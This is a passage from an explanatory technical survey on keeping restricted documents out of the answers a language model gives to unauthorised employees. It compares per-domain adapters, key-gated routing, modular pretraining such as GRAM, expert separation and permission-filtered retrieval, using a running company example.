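The company could use all ten permissions with three models. Ana would have one trained on everything, Ben and Chloe would share one trained on the handbook and the plan, and Dev would have one trained on the handbook and the pay file. Three full copies of a model with 8 billion weights would take up about 48 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a large company might need hundreds of copies.

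Adapters make this much cheaper. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which adds a correction to some of the base model's weights:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA is the same size as W. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. Fine-tuning changes only A and B. Given an activation x, this part of the model computes Wx + BAx.

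In a model with 8 billion weights, a typical matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, A and B have 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 together, which is about 0.4% of the number in W. If the same proportion held throughout the model, the adapter would take up roughly 60 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

For access control, it matters more that the weights now come in separate pieces. An adapter is a much larger version of b, the weight that the system could switch off for some users in the earlier model that computed a + c·b. Training on the pay file changes only the pay adapter. The company can store that adapter as a distinct object with its own name and ACL, so the reference monitor can again control access to it.

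Zhang and colleagues call rigid partitioning of a model's weights impractical because privileged knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from the general abilities that every user needs. They steer the model's activations instead. Their objection is strong against dividing a model after it has learned everything together, but weaker against adapters, which the company trains separately from the start while the general abilities stay in the base model. Jayaraman and colleagues report that models with one adapter per security domain performed about as well as models fine-tuned in the usual way.

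### One adapter for each security domain

Jayaraman and colleagues, most of whom work at Oracle, call such a system a permissioned language model. The software around the model authenticates the user, looks up the list of security domains she may read, and attaches it to each question. She can't change the list, and nothing she writes in a prompt affects which adapters the system uses. The researchers tested three designs.

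In Activate, each domain has one adapter. Each small batch of training examples comes from a single domain and changes only that domain's adapter. When a user asks a question, the system switches on the adapters for her domains. If there are several, it averages their effects on the model's activations.

Merge also trains one adapter per domain. It then combines the weights of these adapters into a new adapter for each set of domains that some user may read. The company has to know these sets in advance. Jayaraman and colleagues tried several ways of combining the weights and chose one that uses singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a large matrix with a smaller one, because it was the most stable.

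Union trains a new adapter for each set of domains, using all the documents in those domains. In the four-document example, this produces the three adapters described above, one for Ana, one for Ben and Chloe, and one for Dev. The training program processes the handbook three times, the plan and the pay file twice each, and the memo once, for a total of eight documents' worth of training instead of four.

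The researchers used two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and four datasets. WMDP and GPQA contain difficult science and security questions in three domains each, SimpleQA has short factual questions in ten domains, and RCV1 has news stories in four domains. To check that the separation worked, they asked questions from one domain with the right adapter switched on, then again with another domain's adapter. They call the average difference in scores the utility gap.

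When each user could read one domain, the gap was largest on SimpleQA, at about 0.50, which means the right adapter gave the exact answer about 50 percentage points more often than the wrong one. The next table shows the same measure for Llama when each user could read two domains.

| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
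| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Activate and Merge did much worse than Union on three of the four datasets, because combining adapters made the model worse at answering questions its user was entitled to ask. Jayaraman and colleagues report "catastrophic performance degradation" for Activate with more than two domains. Each adapter learned its correction to the base model independently, so averaging four of them leaves a quarter of the useful correction and mixes in three others that may be irrelevant. Merge's performance declined more gradually, and Union still performed well with more than four domains.

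The cheapest design works worst for the person with the widest access. Ben needs two adapters, which Activate can barely handle, but Ana needs four.

Union avoids that problem but requires more training. With n domains there are up to 2ⁿ possible sets, which is 16 for the company's four domains, 1,024 for ten and over a billion for thirty. The real number is surely much smaller, as Jayaraman and colleagues expect, because a company never needs more sets than it has employees. The four employees need three. But a company with 5,000 employees and finely divided permissions could still need hundreds of adapters. Sun and colleagues, who cite a related system named AC-LoRA, object that such fixed divisions scale poorly as roles and permission levels multiply.

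### Separation and leakage

The utility gap measures how differently the adapters behave, not how much they leak. If the right adapter answers 90% of questions and the wrong one 40%, the gap is 0.50. It is also 0.50 if the right adapter answers 50% and the wrong one answers none. In the first case, the wrong adapter's 40% might be a leak or general knowledge that the base model already had, and the gap doesn't show which. The gap is an absolute difference, so it would be positive even if the wrong adapter did better than the right one.

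A low gap doesn't prove a leak either. On RCV1, the gap for Activate fell to 0.03 with two domains only because the adapters had become less useful. The system still never used an adapter that the user wasn't entitled to.

Their second measure uses membership inference to test whether an auditor can tell from the model's behaviour which domain's adapter is switched on. A high score is therefore good here, although in membership inference it is usually a bad sign. With one domain per user, the average AUC was between 0.93 and 1.00, depending on the dataset and the method. Jayaraman and colleagues consider this the better test, since the score stayed high when the utility gap fell. But this test, too, measures separation and doesn't count secrets that a user could extract.

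Both measures can catch gross errors, such as a program that loads the same adapter for everyone, but a rare error would barely change them. If the system gave users a forbidden adapter in one request out of a hundred, a gap of 0.50 would fall only to 0.495, still far above the 0.2 that Jayaraman and colleagues consider sufficient. The assurance that Ben can't get at the pay adapter comes from the design. Ordinary software selects the adapters based on his permissions, and engineers can inspect and test that software as they would a file server.

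### Keys that select an adapter

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, describe LOCKET, a system that uses a secret key to choose the adapter. The key determines which weights the model uses, whereas SudoLM's key changed how one set of weights behaved. Users with the right key get a "revealing" adapter trained on the original documents. Everyone else gets a "defended" adapter, which is protected by removing personal details from the training documents, by training with differential privacy, or by both.

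A small neural network chooses the adapter. The key is a string of 20 letters and digits that the system treats as a single token and places first in the prompt. The network's only input is the base model's activations at that position. Since the model processes text from left to right, those activations can't depend on anything later in the prompt, so no instruction there can change the choice. The system then removes the key and generates the answer with the selected adapter.

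Only one token matters to the network, so this design can be tested exhaustively, which is impossible for a learned refusal. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried all 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary in that position, and only the key unlocked the revealing adapter. Another 3,922 prompts, including jailbreaks and damaged keys, all went to the right adapter. It isn't obvious why the choice needs a neural network, though, since ordinary software could compare the key with a stored list. Jayaraman and colleagues do roughly this with the user's login.

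To measure leakage, the researchers gave an attacker a passage with a person's name missing and 50 candidates to choose from, so random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. On court judgments, an attacker using Qwen3-8B picked the right name 52.6% of the time with the correct key and 7.5% with a wrong key or none. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 65.8% and 6.3%. In a separate test with Llama 3.2 1B, the attacker generated up to 15,000 texts and recovered 46 personal details with the key, but at most three without it.

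Most of the remaining success without a key probably comes from context, such as a first name or a nationality elsewhere in the passage. Another experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, which used a separate adapter for each of three datasets, supports this. An adapter trained on a different dataset still found the right name in 3.9% to 10.4% of cases. The defended adapter scored about the same, 5.1% to 11.7%.

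More seriously, the defended adapter has still learned from the restricted documents. Removing names from the merger memo doesn't hide the merger, and giving Ben this adapter would break the rule that he must have clearance for every training document. In a membership test on the court judgments, the AUC was 0.689 with the key. Without the key, it was still 0.628 when the defence was scrubbing, and only differential privacy reduced it to roughly chance, at 0.503.

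Shaaban and Elmahallawy acknowledge that the protection is no stronger than the defence used to train the second adapter. A company can avoid this problem by giving people without a key either the base model or an adapter trained only on documents they may read. A stolen key unlocks the revealing adapter until the company replaces the key, which requires retraining the small network but neither adapter.

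An adapter can memorise its training documents even if it is small. In the researchers' tests, an attacker with the correct key picked the right name in 19.6% of cases at rank 4 and 34.6% at rank 16. An adapter should therefore be available only to people who are allowed to read the documents it was trained on.

### Two models that must agree

Another drawback of giving each group its own weights is that each model learns from fewer documents. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) describes a method meant to avoid this by letting everyone benefit from all the documents without learning their secrets. The method divides the documents' access levels (the paper's term for security domains) into two halves and trains one model on each half. At each step in an answer, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, and the system gives a token a high probability only if both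 models do.

The calculation starts by dividing each probability by a typical value for that model:

r(t) = p(t) / g

Here p(t) is the model's probability for the token t, and g is the geometric mean of its probabilities for all tokens. The system then takes the smaller of the two models' values, min(r₁(t), r₂(t)), for every token and rescales the results to add up to 1. The harmonic mean, 2r₁r₂ / (r₁ + r₂), also works, because it is never more than twice the smaller value.

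Suppose again that Ben considers 40 figures equally likely for Chloe's salary, and that these are the only possible next tokens. The model trained on the pay file gives the correct figure a probability of 97% and divides the rest equally among the other 39. The second model was not trained on the pay file and gives each figure 2.5%. An ordinary average of the two would give the correct figure about 50%. The minimum rule gives it about 3.0%, hardly more than the 2.5% chance of a blind guess.

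This alone would also hide the salary from Dev. The system therefore prepares a version for each access level, in which the model that wasn't trained on that level's documents is now trained on them too. In Dev's version, both models have been trained on the salaries and give the same correct answer.

Segal and colleagues tested this on film reviews, treating each of 50 films as an access level, and on recipes for ten kinds of dish. They measured usefulness by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. To measure leakage, they tested whether an attacker could use a model's probabilities to distinguish a real secret, such as an actor's name or an unusual ingredient, from a substitute.

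| Design | Perplexity: recipes | Perplexity: reviews | Attack AUC: recipes | Attack AUC: reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A separate model for each level | 27.9 | 54.2 | not tested | not tested |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Separate models were much less useful than one model trained on everything, and DOMBA recovered nearly all of the difference. It also did well in a harder test, in which the researchers planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each access level's documents. After ordinary training on the recipes, only about one in 23,000 phrases of the same length was more probable than the planted one, compared with about one in seven with DOMBA.

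The researchers chose a very small base model from 2018, with 117 million weights, because it contained little information about recent films. Current models write fluently before fine-tuning and may lose less from a small training set, so the case for sharing could be weaker than the table suggests.

DOMBA also gives up the strict guarantee of separate models. One of the two models behind Ben's answers was trained on the pay file, and an AUC of 0.62 is better than guessing. Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how much more probability the combined model can give a token than either of the two models gives it. That limit protects a secret only if one of the models hasn't learned it, so access levels that share a secret have to go in the same half. Segal and colleagues suspect that companies can usually arrange this because company documents cover many topics, but they haven't tested it.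 If the merger appears in the memo, the engineering plan and the pay file, all three have to go in the same half, which leaves only the handbook for training the other model. Running two models for every answer also takes more computation than running one.

### Adapters for many customers

Adapters work well for companies that host models for other organisations, known as tenants. The company can keep one base model in memory and add a tenant's adapter when one of that tenant's employees asks a question. At the rough size calculated earlier, a thousand adapters would take up about 60 gigabytes, compared with 16,000 gigabytes for a thousand full models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), whose method builds separate modules into the model during pretraining, cites S-LoRA, a system for serving thousands of adapters at once.

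Such a service can isolate each tenant's training documents and the adapter trained on them. The tenants share the base model, the hardware and the software that matches requests to adapters. Sharing the base model is harmless as long as the provider never trains it on the tenants' documents. The matching software needs more care, because a mistake could lead the service to answer one company's question with another's adapter. Servers also save time by storing intermediate results, and a result computed with one tenant's adapter must not be reused in another tenant's answer. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to minimise what users share applies to both the matching software and the stored results, but these are ordinary programming problems that engineers can find and fix.

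A tenant's adapter separates one company from another but doesn't separate the people within a company. If the company fine-tunes its adapter on all four documents and lets every employee use it, competitors can't reach the pay file, but Ben can query weights trained on it. To protect the pay file from him, the company would have to divide its adapter by security domain or follow Bhatt and colleagues' rule.

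### When permissions change

Separate weights make some permission changes easy. If Ben moves to sales and loses access to the engineering plan, an administrator can remove him from the ACL of every adapter trained on the plan. From his next question on, the system will answer him without those adapters, and Chloe will keep her access to them. No training method for a shared model does this as cleanly.

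The design determines what Ben can still use. With Activate, he loses only access to the plan and keeps the handbook adapter. With Union, his old adapter covered both the handbook and the plan, and none of the company's three adapters covers the handbook alone, so he has no fine-tuned model until the company trains a new one. Bhatt and colleagues' single model for Ana, Ben and Chloe has the same drawback. The company must either exclude Ben or retrain the model without the plan, which would make it worse for Chloe. Bhatt and colleagues mention changes to ACLs as future work.

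The company can respond slowly when permissions widen. If it announces the merger and opens the memo to everyone, the old adapters are out of date but still safe. When permissions narrow, it has to withdraw the affected adapters immediately, and people may have to wait for replacements.

Deleting a document works in a similar way. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divides a collection of documents among adapters that the system combines as needed, partly so that a company can remove documents with a guarantee that the model can't recall them. If only one adapter has learned from a document, the company can discard that adapter and train a new one on its remaining documents. Unlearning tries to imitate this kind of retraining, which here involves only a small part of the collection. *AdapterSwap* also uses new adapters to add batches of documents without making the model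 forget older ones.

Moving a document from one security domain to another is harder. With one adapter per domain, the company must urgently retrain the old domain's adapter but can update the new domain's later. With Union, it must withdraw every adapter that covers the old domain but not the new one. With ten domains and every possible combination in use, moving one document would affect 256 adapters.

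## Can one model be built from parts that are switched on by permission?

Unlike adapters, which are added after a model's main training, several designs divide the model itself so that parts of it can be switched off or removed for some users. These designs are the strongest challenge to the claim that permissions can't be enforced on knowledge stored in weights. Judging them requires knowing whether restricted data changes weights that everyone uses, whether the serving system or the model selects the parts, how many domains the researchers tested, and whether they withheld a broad capability, such as hazardous biology, or the contents of particular documents.

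### Putting permissions into the update rule

No ACL appears in the ordinary update rule. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, adds a term where one could go. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe it as masking the updates during training so that chosen data changes only designated regions of a network, which developers can then remove. In the notation used earlier, the rule becomes

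θ′ = θ − η Σᵢ mᵢ ⊙ ∇ℓ(dᵢ; θ)

The mask mᵢ is 1 for every weight that document dᵢ may change and 0 for every other weight. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the mask and the gradient entry by entry.

Keeping restricted data out of shared weights takes two rules. Restricted documents must never update those weights, and restricted parts must be off whenever the program does update them. The earlier model that computed a + c·b shows why the second rule is needed. Suppose the handbook's mask allows it to change only a, and the pay file's mask allows it to change only b. After one step, a is 0.2 and b is 0.3. If b is off while the program trains on the handbook again, the next step takes a to 0.38, the value that the handbook alone would have produced. If b is on, the model's output is already 0.5, so the handbook's gradient is smaller and a reaches only 0.35, which means the pay file has influenced a without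 ever updating it.

### A shared core with removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published in July 2026, applies gradient routing to the main training of a language model. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules to each of the model's MLP layers, where much of a model's knowledge seems to be stored. Given an activation h, such a layer computes

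h′ = E₀(h) + Σᵢ sᵢ Eᵢ(h)

E₀ is the large core of the layer and is always on. Each Eᵢ is a small module for one restricted domain. The serving system, not the model, sets each switch sᵢ to 1 or 0, so nothing in a prompt can change it.

Each training passage has a domain label. A restricted passage goes through the core and its domain's module. The program always updates the module, but updates the core only with a set probability, which was 0.3 or 0.5 in the main experiments. A general passage always updates the core, and the program sometimes switches on a random module as well so that the core learns to work with or without one.

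The researchers measured the results as compute ratios. If a model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training, its ratio for virology is 0.6. Even a model that never trained on virology scores well above 0, because training on general English helps it predict any English text.

They first trained small models on children's stories, with four of the 48 topics restricted. The table compares GRAM with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, and with models trained separately on filtered data. For the last column, the researchers briefly retrained each model on the topics it was supposed to lack.

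| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came close to the filtered models on every measure and needed one training run instead of five. When its alien module was on, it continued a story about a strange whirring noise by introducing a small alien. When the module was off, it wrote that the noise came from tiny robots.

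In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again performed about as well as separately trained models and lost little general ability. It also resisted retraining on 512 passages from each missing domain much better than MaxEnt did. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, performance on the removed domains fell further behind as the models grew, although the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once.

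Ordinary adapters did about as well as GRAM on most of these measures, but GRAM was better at combining domains. Its performance held up with all four modules on, whereas switching on all four adapters together worsened results in every domain. This is an advantage for Ana, who needs access to all four of her company's domains.

GRAM was also less affected by missing labels. When half the training data had no label, its ratio for removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a filtered model that treated unlabelled text as general. The virology module apparently absorbed much of the information in the unlabelled virology papers. This might help a company whose employees paste restricted text into the wrong files, if the text resembles the module's other training data.

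### What reaches the core

For access control, GRAM's weak point is the core that everyone uses, because restricted text updates it in a third to a half of cases. Letting restricted text update the core makes the model more capable but weakens the separation. In a version where restricted stories never updated the core, the ratio for removed topics fell to 0.69, while general stories scored 0.90 and kept topics 0.88. When restricted stories always updated the core, the three figures were 0.89, 0.97 and 1.04.

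Blocking those updates would still leave the indirect path from the example with a and b, because the program sometimes trains the core with a restricted module switched on. The researchers tried omitting that step, but only in runs where restricted stories still updated the core 30% of the time. Adapters close both paths if the base model is trained only on general text and then kept fixed.

GRAM is meant to keep hazardous capabilities away from most users, so it probably does little harm if the core learns a little virology. But if the core learns Chloe's salary, Ben may be able to extract it. The researchers measured loss over whole domains, and that loss would hardly change if the model had memorized one salary.

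### Choosing experts without leaking

FlexOlmo (2025) separates its data more strictly. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain several alternative parts, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* describes FlexOlmo's modules as independently trained, so that an operator can include or exclude each one. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, see two drawbacks in such designs, which need a separate expert for every data source and, by fully separating the sources, prevent the model from learning across them. FlexOlmo therefore suits an organisation with a few large collections better than one with thousands of small ACLs.

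Keeping the experts separate is also not enough, because the choice of expert can leak. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, treat that choice as a problem of information-flow control, the branch of security concerned with where information ends up as well as who opens which file. They apply noninterference to trained models. For any two training sets D and D′ that agree on every domain in a user's permissions a, and for any prompt x, they require

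M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

where M_D(a, x) gives the probabilities of the possible answers from a model trained on D.

In most mixture-of-experts models, a router trained on all the data selects the experts. If the router had been trained on the merger memo, the memo could affect which permitted expert answered Ben's question, even with the memo's expert switched off. Tiwari and colleagues replace the router with a fixed calculation. They train one expert, in practice an adapter, for each security domain. The system compares the user's text with a numerical summary of each domain the user may read and selects the closest few, usually three. It then weights the selected experts' predictions by how well each expert has predicted the text so far. If the system used only the plan's expert and the handbook's expert, and the plan's expert gave Ben's text three times the probability that the handbook's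 did, their weights would be 75% and 25%.

One of their shortcuts appears to violate their own definition. To speed up the search, it groups similar domains in advance, using the summaries of all domains. A change to the pay file could therefore put the handbook and the plan in different groups and alter which experts the system selects for Ben. A slower version avoids this by comparing his text with each permitted domain separately, and it took only 0.16 seconds for 10,000 domains.

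The researchers treated 50 Reddit forums and 79 code repositories as security domains and tried hundreds of random sets of permissions. With access to all 50 forums, their system's perplexity was about 38% lower than before fine-tuning, compared with 48% lower for an ordinary model fine-tuned on everything. With access to only one forum, it was 11.5% lower on average. Wider access improved the results, whereas the Activate design of Jayaraman and colleagues broke down beyond two domains. This is probably because the researchers' system uses only the most relevant experts and combines their predictions. When it merged the experts' weights instead, the improvement shrank from 38% to 29%.

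This is good evidence that strict separation can work with dozens of domains and many different sets of permissions. However, the models (GPT-2 and OPT) are old, and perplexity doesn't measure whether a user could get a particular fact from a document she is allowed to read. The test with 10,000 domains measured only speed and memory.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM needs labelled data from the start of training. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues tried to separate knowledge that a mixture-of-experts model had already learned. Their method, REX, finds the experts that process hazardous text more often than ordinary text, and copies them. It then continues training with a mask, so that hazardous text updates only the copies and ordinary text updates only the original experts. Both kinds of text update the router. The hazardous knowledge in the originals gradually fades,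 and the developer removes the copies before releasing the model publicly.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the copies lowered accuracy on questions about biological hazards by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points. The researchers then put the copies back, fine-tuned the full model on 250 million tokens, and removed the copies again to make a new public version. Accuracy on the hazard questions rose from 32.4% in the old public version to 42.8% in the new one. The same fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a version treated with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. This test measured the effect of the developer's own later training, not of fine-tuning by someone who has only the public version.

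Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts and in shared weights that REX never changes, so they remove the copied experts and then apply a light round of RMU. They tested two domains, biology and cybersecurity. Within the full model, the router selects the experts, and the actual access control is giving the public a different version of the model. A company needs REX less for its own documents, because it can go back to the model it had before fine-tuning and train separate parts from there.

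### A key that rearranges the weights

A developer that has published a model's weights no longer controls the system that would switch parts off. In June 2026, *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* proposed hiding capabilities in published weights behind a secret key. The key is a list of swaps between layers that rearranges about 5% of the weights. The model works normally without the key, and applying the swaps gives it extra abilities.

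The developer has to train both arrangements together from the start. The 5% are trained only in the keyed arrangement, so the public one comes to rely on the other 95%. The developer then trains the 5% on private data and penalises any change in the public model's predictions. With a sparing training schedule, supporting the key adds about 5% to the main training computation.

In a test very close to the pay file, the researchers taught a model with 180 million weights 400 invented biographies, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The model recalled every biography perfectly with the key and none without it. Further training without the key on half the biographies revealed nothing about the other half. The model gave almost no correct answers unless more than 90% of the key was right.

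These results are impressive for particular facts, but the private data still changes weights that the public arrangement uses. Only a penalty in training keeps the public answers the same, and the researchers offer no proof of security. A simple detector could partly identify the 5% from the size of the weights, but it couldn't work out the swaps.

The system also fits a company's permissions poorly. The largest test had three private tiers, each including everything in the tiers below it, but neither Ben's access nor Dev's includes all of the other's. If Ben has downloaded the weights and received a key, the company can't take the private knowledge back when he changes jobs.

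### A removable part for every article

Ghosal and colleagues come closest to permissions for individual documents. They trained a billion-weight model on Wikipedia and gave each of about 6 million articles its own removable part. Every MLP layer has 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. A random-number generator, seeded with the article's title, chooses 100 of those 8,000 for that article. Each neuron in the pool therefore serves about 75,000 articles, but any two articles share only one or two neurons on average.

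A fact ends up in the article's own neurons even though nothing forces it there. The always-on neurons also learn from every article, but training on millions of other articles keeps disturbing them. That training disturbs the article's own neurons less, so they learn the fact sooner. Once the model predicts the fact well, the gradients for it shrink, and whatever the always-on neurons had learned of it fades.

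The researchers switched off an article's neurons and used the most similar article's neurons instead. The model lost most of the facts found only in the switched-off article and kept facts that several articles shared. On average, it closely matched a model retrained without the article, which is the right comparison for noninterference. The researchers also tested resistance to adversarial prompts and to further training, but only for a larger target, the Harry Potter books. In those tests too, the model behaved much like one that had never seen the books.

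This design could handle changes to ACLs very well. If the engineering plan had its own neurons, removing Ben from its ACL would only require the serving system to stop switching them on for him. But Ghosal and colleagues built the method for unlearning and didn't test it with permissions. The method fails the strict requirement because every article updates the always-on neurons. The experiments also used only one article's neurons at a time, but Ana might ask a question that requires two documents, such as how the merger would affect the payroll.

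### From a few capabilities to thousands of lists

| Design | Does restricted data change shared weights? | Who selects the parts? | Domains tested | What the parts contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | Yes, some of the time | Serving system | 4 subjects, up to 20 story topics | Broad capabilities |
| FlexOlmo | No | Operator includes or excludes experts | One expert per data source | Whole data collections |
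| Tiwari and colleagues | No | Serving system, by a fixed calculation | 50 forums, 79 code repositories | A forum's or repository's text |
| REX | Yes, in the original training | Router; developer removes experts | 2 subjects | Broad capabilities |
| Keyed weights | Yes | Whoever holds the key | Up to 3 private tiers | Languages, instruction-following, 400 biographies |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Yes | Serving system, one article at a time | About 6 million articles | Facts from single articles |

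None of these designs has been shown to do everything the company needs. The designs that keep restricted data out of shared weights divide the data into fairly large collections. The only design tested on millions of documents trains shared weights on all of those documents.

Success with a few broad capabilities doesn't carry over to thousands of ACLs, partly because of the modules' total size. At the module size used in the main GRAM experiment, a thousand modules would contain about 49 billion weights, attached to a model with 800 million. Most ACLs would also cover far less text than the 40 million tokens that each module in that experiment had. When the researchers divided a fixed amount of restricted text among 20 story topics instead of 4, the separation became slightly weaker.

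Permissions also divide documents differently from subjects. Virology papers have their own vocabulary, which makes it easier for a module to specialise in them. The handbook and the pay file describe the same employees in similar language, and the same fact about the merger may appear in documents with different ACLs. A company also changes its permissions all the time, while subjects stay the same from week to week. If the company restricts a document that GRAM's core has already learned as general text, switching off a module won't remove what the core learned.

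A convincing experiment would train one model on documents with thousands of overlapping ACLs and plant a unique fact in each restricted document. Researchers would compare the model's answers for many users with those of a model trained only on what each user may read. They would count every planted fact that leaked instead of averaging leakage over a domain. Then they would change ACLs and move and add documents for several months, repeating the comparison without retraining the whole model. The model would still have to give users with wide access good answers that draw on several documents.

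Even a perfect score would cover only the prompts the researchers tried. To match a file server, the design would also have to prevent any restricted document from affecting, directly or through another part of the model, the weights used to answer someone who isn't allowed to read it. Engineers could then verify the separation by inspecting the training program and the software that sets the switches.

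## Why do organisations prefer retrieval with per-user permissions?

A company doesn't have to divide a model's weights if it never trains the model on restricted documents. It can keep all four documents in a store with their ACLs and retrieve only the passages each employee may read. All four employees can share one model, because its weights hold nothing from the pay file or the memo. The permissions apply to named documents again, so ordinary software can enforce them deterministically.

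### Dev asks about the merger

Suppose Dev asks the company's assistant, "Are we planning a merger?" An indexing program has already split each document into passages and turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It stored each passage and its embedding with a copy of the document's ACL.

In Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service on which companies build such assistants, that copy has up to three fields. According to Microsoft's *Indexing document access control lists (ACLs) using the push REST APIs (preview)*, they hold user IDs, group IDs and the storage container that a role may open. User u may read document d if at least one field matches:

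u ∈ users(d), or groups(u) ∩ groups(d) ≠ ∅, or container(d) ∈ containers(u)

Here containers(u) means the containers that u's roles let her read. For the merger memo, the company would put Ana's ID in the first field and leave the others empty. The special value "all" opens a document to everyone, whatever the other fields contain, so if an administrator adds the group "board" to a document but leaves its user field at "all", everyone can still read it.

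When Dev logs in, the company authenticates him, and the assistant sends his question to the search service with an access token that identifies him. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* describes how the service then takes the user's ID from the token, looks up the user's groups, builds a filter from both and adds it to the query automatically. Dev's wording doesn't affect the filter, so he can't get past it by changing how he asks, as he might with a trained refusal.

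The search engine compares the embedding of Dev's question with those of the passages he may read. The memo would be the best match, but the filter excludes it. The engine returns a handbook passage about what happens to staff shares if the company changes hands, and perhaps a few less relevant passages. These go into the prompt, and the model answers that the handbook covers staff shares in a takeover but that it found nothing about a planned merger. If Ana asks the same question, the memo's passages rank first and the model cites them. Dev gets the same answer as he would if the memo did not exist, as noninterference requires, provided the memo doesn't affect how the engine ranks other passages.

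Citations are also easier to check with retrieval than when a model names its sources from memory, as Khalifa and colleagues trained one to do. The software has a list of the passages it put in the prompt, so it can reject a citation to anything else. The model may still credit a sentence to the wrong passage, but Dev is allowed to read every passage on the list.

If more than one person will see the result, the filter needs to check each person's permissions. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to draft a reply to Ben. If the filter checked only Ana's permissions, the memo, which Ben may not read, could enter the prompt and then the reply. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore retrieve only the documents both may read, which are the handbook and the plan. If Ana reviews each draft before it is sent, the system can instead ask for her explicit consent to use a document that Ben may not read. Bhatt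 and colleagues would exclude such documents if the system sends emails by itself.

### Filtering before or after the search

The system can apply the permission filter before the search engine picks the closest passages or afterwards. Either way the memo stays out of Dev's prompt, but the results can differ. Let D be all the passages, P(u) the ones user u may read, and top(k, X) the k passages in X that are closest to the question. Then

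filtering before: top(k, P(u))

filtering after: top(k, D) ∩ P(u)

Suppose k is 5, and the five passages closest to Dev's question are four from the memo and one from the handbook. If the system filters afterwards, it discards the four memo passages and gives the model only one. The model doesn't receive a second handbook passage, on notice periods after a change of ownership, because it ranked seventh. Dev is allowed to read that passage and would find it useful, and the system would have included it if it had filtered first.

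The loss is worst for people who may read only a small part of a large store. If Dev could read 1% of the passages, and permission were unrelated to relevance, then 95% of the time a list of five would contain nothing he may read (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). The engine would have to fetch about 500 passages to find five for him. People mostly ask about their own work, so the real loss is probably much smaller, except when they ask about something restricted.

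A shortened list also leaks information. If the assistant normally cites five passages and Dev sees one, he can infer that four passages he isn't allowed to read matched his question better than most of what he may read. He might even learn which company the memo is about by naming possible merger partners one at a time and watching the length of the list. Filtering first avoids this, because forbidden passages never take up places in the list.

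One compromise is to fetch more passages than the model needs, remove those the user isn't allowed to see, and keep the first five that remain. If the engine continues until it has five permitted passages, the result is the same as filtering first. If it stops at a fixed number, such as 50, both problems return whenever nearly all of those passages are forbidden.

Filtering after the search, however, leaves only a few passages to check, so the system can look up each one's permissions on the original file server instead of relying on a copied ACL that may be out of date. A system could also do both, using the copied ACLs to filter the search and then checking the remaining passages against the original permissions. If the second check removed a passage, the shorter list would reveal something only about a document that the user could read until recently.

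It isn't entirely clear whether Azure AI Search applies its permission filter before or after it searches. Microsoft describes the filter as matching the user against the ACLs of every document in the index, which suggests that it runs first. But in an overview, Microsoft says the service checks the permissions of "documents returned in search results". A company can find out by testing whether a user still gets a full list of results when the best matches are documents they aren't allowed to see. If the permission check fails, for instance because the group lookup is unavailable, the service returns an error instead of a partly filtered list.

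### Revoking, deleting and auditing

When Ben moves to sales and loses access to the engineering plan, his next search should leave the plan out. The company doesn't have to retrain anything, and Chloe notices no difference. How quickly the plan disappears from Ben's results depends on how he had access. Azure AI Search looks up his groups when he searches, so if his access came from the engineering group, removing him from it should be enough, apart from any caching delay. If the plan's ACL named him personally, the change has to reach the copy in the index first.

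Microsoft warns of a "timing lag" before the service recognises changed permissions, but gives no figure. If a company updated its index every hour, a change would take up to an hour to take effect, and half an hour on average. Until then, the system would keep giving Ben passages from the plan, because it would be relying on a remembered permission check, which Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. This is a weakness, but a company can predict how long the lag will last and pay to shorten it, whereas a model trained on the plan keeps what it learned until somebody retrains it.

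Microsoft offers companies that use SharePoint two types of connection. One copies documents and their ACLs into the index, and the other leaves them in SharePoint and relies on SharePoint's own permissions. The second should avoid most of the delay because there is no separate copy of the ACL to go stale.

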